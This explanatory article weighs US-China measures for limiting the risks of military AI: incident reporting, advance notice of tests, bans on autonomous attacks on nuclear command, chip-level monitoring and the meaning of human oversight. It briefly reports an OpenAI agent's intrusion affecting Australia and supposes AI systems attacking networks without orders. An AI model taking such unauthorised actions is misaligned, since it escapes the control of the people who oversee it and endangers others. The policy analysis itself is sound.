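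A low threshold for reporting incidents seems better, as long as the two sides have enough technical staff to handle the reports. Suppose each government reports 30 small incidents over several years, and the other can confirm most of them from its own computer records. A 31st report from either, made during a crisis, would be more believable than a first one. A government might build up such a record to deceive its rival later, but it would have to reveal many real mistakes first.

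Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion. During a delay like that, Washington and Beijing would have no information about the incident to share over a communication line.

Even a well-informed government may not answer a call, as the spy balloon incident of 2023 showed. It may also be harder for a Chinese official to know whom to call in Washington than for an American official to know whom to call in Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear arms control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, while in Washington responsibility for AI is spread across the White House, State Department, Pentagon and other agencies.

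### Announcing tests in advance

Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow must give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. A warning officer who knows a test is due has less reason to fear the launch. The two sides could also give notice of large exercises with autonomous drones. This would be fairly easy to check, because satellites could show whether the drones appeared at the announced place and time.

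Notices of cyber tests would be much harder to agree on. A notice would tell the other side's defenders what to look for, and an operator can't announce an intrusion it doesn't expect. It might help to announce only that a test is under way and give a contact for reporting strange behaviour. That would reveal little about the method and could have shortened the delay in a case like Australia's.

A state that announces an exercise could still be using it as cover for an attack. In 1983 Soviet officials worried that a NATO exercise might be such a cover. Notices will therefore work better if each side keeps its most threatening forces out of its exercises, so that the other has less to fear if a notice is false.

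### Tasks that AI would be forbidden to do

In September, an American and a Chinese expert proposed firmer limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Both took part in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that has run since 2019, but neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

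Each government would give up little by accepting these rules. A state gains almost nothing from an AI agent that attacks a nuclear-armed rival without orders, and it could suffer terribly, so each side has a reason to obey even if nobody can check. A violation would also leave some evidence, since the victim might find the intruder, although the victim would struggle to prove that no human had ordered the attack.

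The rules would not address a bigger danger, which is that humans could still order the same attacks. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, people made every decision to attack nuclear command, so Sisson's rule would have permitted all of those attacks. Banning all attacks on nuclear command systems, whoever ordered them, would do more for crisis stability. It would also be much harder to negotiate, because armed forces that plan to limit the damage of a nuclear war want to keep the option of such attacks, and spying on a network can look just like preparing to disable it.

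Both governments have reasons to be wary of going further. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, according to the same Reuters report. China objects to AI safety becoming a pretext for restricting its access to technology. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, despite two earlier summits in 2026.

### Checks built into chips

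Chips are easier to count than software, so some researchers want to build the checks into the chips. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would sit in a casing that would reveal tampering, along with a second processor that monitors the chip's work. The second processor could, for example, block the chip from joining a training run above an agreed size, or confirm that the owner had run certain tests. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could agree on new rules later without replacing the chips.

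The idea suits limits on training very large models better than limits on most military uses of AI. Developers train such models on thousands of chips in data centres that are hard to hide, while a drone can run its targeting software on one small chip. Older chips without the second processor would also remain in use. Data from a chip can show how much computing it has done, but not whether an officer thought carefully before approving a strike.

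Each side would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia over suspected back doors in chips it sold to China, which Nvidia denied. Armed forces would be even more suspicious of a device a rival had helped design, and would surely refuse to put one in their nuclear command systems. American control over chip supply may not help for long either. Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 while it tries to develop its own chips, so a working agreement would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as in those making American-designed chips.

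A simpler use of the same methods might help after an accident. An operator could regularly give its rival a coded fingerprint of its system's activity records without revealing the records themselves. If the system later broke into a nuclear network, the operator could release the relevant records, and the rival could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed them since. This would not prove that the records were genuine to begin with, but forging them in advance would take planning and a correct guess about which incident the operator would need to explain.

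### Does a human in the loop change anything?

Sceptics argue that all these promises rest on a phrase, "in the loop", that means little. A person is "in the loop" if a system needs their approval before it acts, no matter how little they know or how fast they have to decide. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the erosion of human oversight among the new risks of AI-powered weapons.

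The sceptics' best evidence is the strike on the school in Minab. The head of Central Command says humans always decide what to shoot, and if so, the strike complied with both of Bessent's phrases. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 proposed targets, of which 50 are mistakes. With enough time and a recent photograph of each site, the officer might catch 40 of the mistakes. In a hurry, and with the automation bias that a usually reliable system encourages, the same officer might catch only five, even though there is still a human in the loop.

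The two countries also mean different things by human control. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that American and Chinese experts have kept parallel lists of AI terms since 2024 so that each side can understand what the other means. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), China has begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the Americans do not use. Jiang wants a shared definition because otherwise both governments could use the same words to justify very different levels of autonomy.

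Requiring a person's approval can still matter, even if it is a weak safeguard. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers disbelieved their computers' false warnings of attack. A fully automatic system would have had nobody to do that. Requiring approval also slows an exchange between two sides' machines, and it leaves somebody who can be asked afterwards why they agreed.

This is a good argument for keeping the human, but it doesn't make the phrase a useful promise. The officers who stopped the false alarms could look at separate sensors, and Petrov knew his system's faults. Staff working on Minab had neither advantage. A useful promise would therefore describe the conditions in which people decide. It could require that they have evidence that does not pass through the same software, and that they can refuse without punishment.

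Governments could test whether such conditions work by slipping false targets or false warnings into exercises and counting how many their staff catch. They would be reluctant to show a rival the results, since a low score would reveal a weakness and the rival couldn't be sure a high score was real. But they could run the tests without a rival's consent. The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack, and it could apply the same rule to an AI system's warning that an attack is coming.
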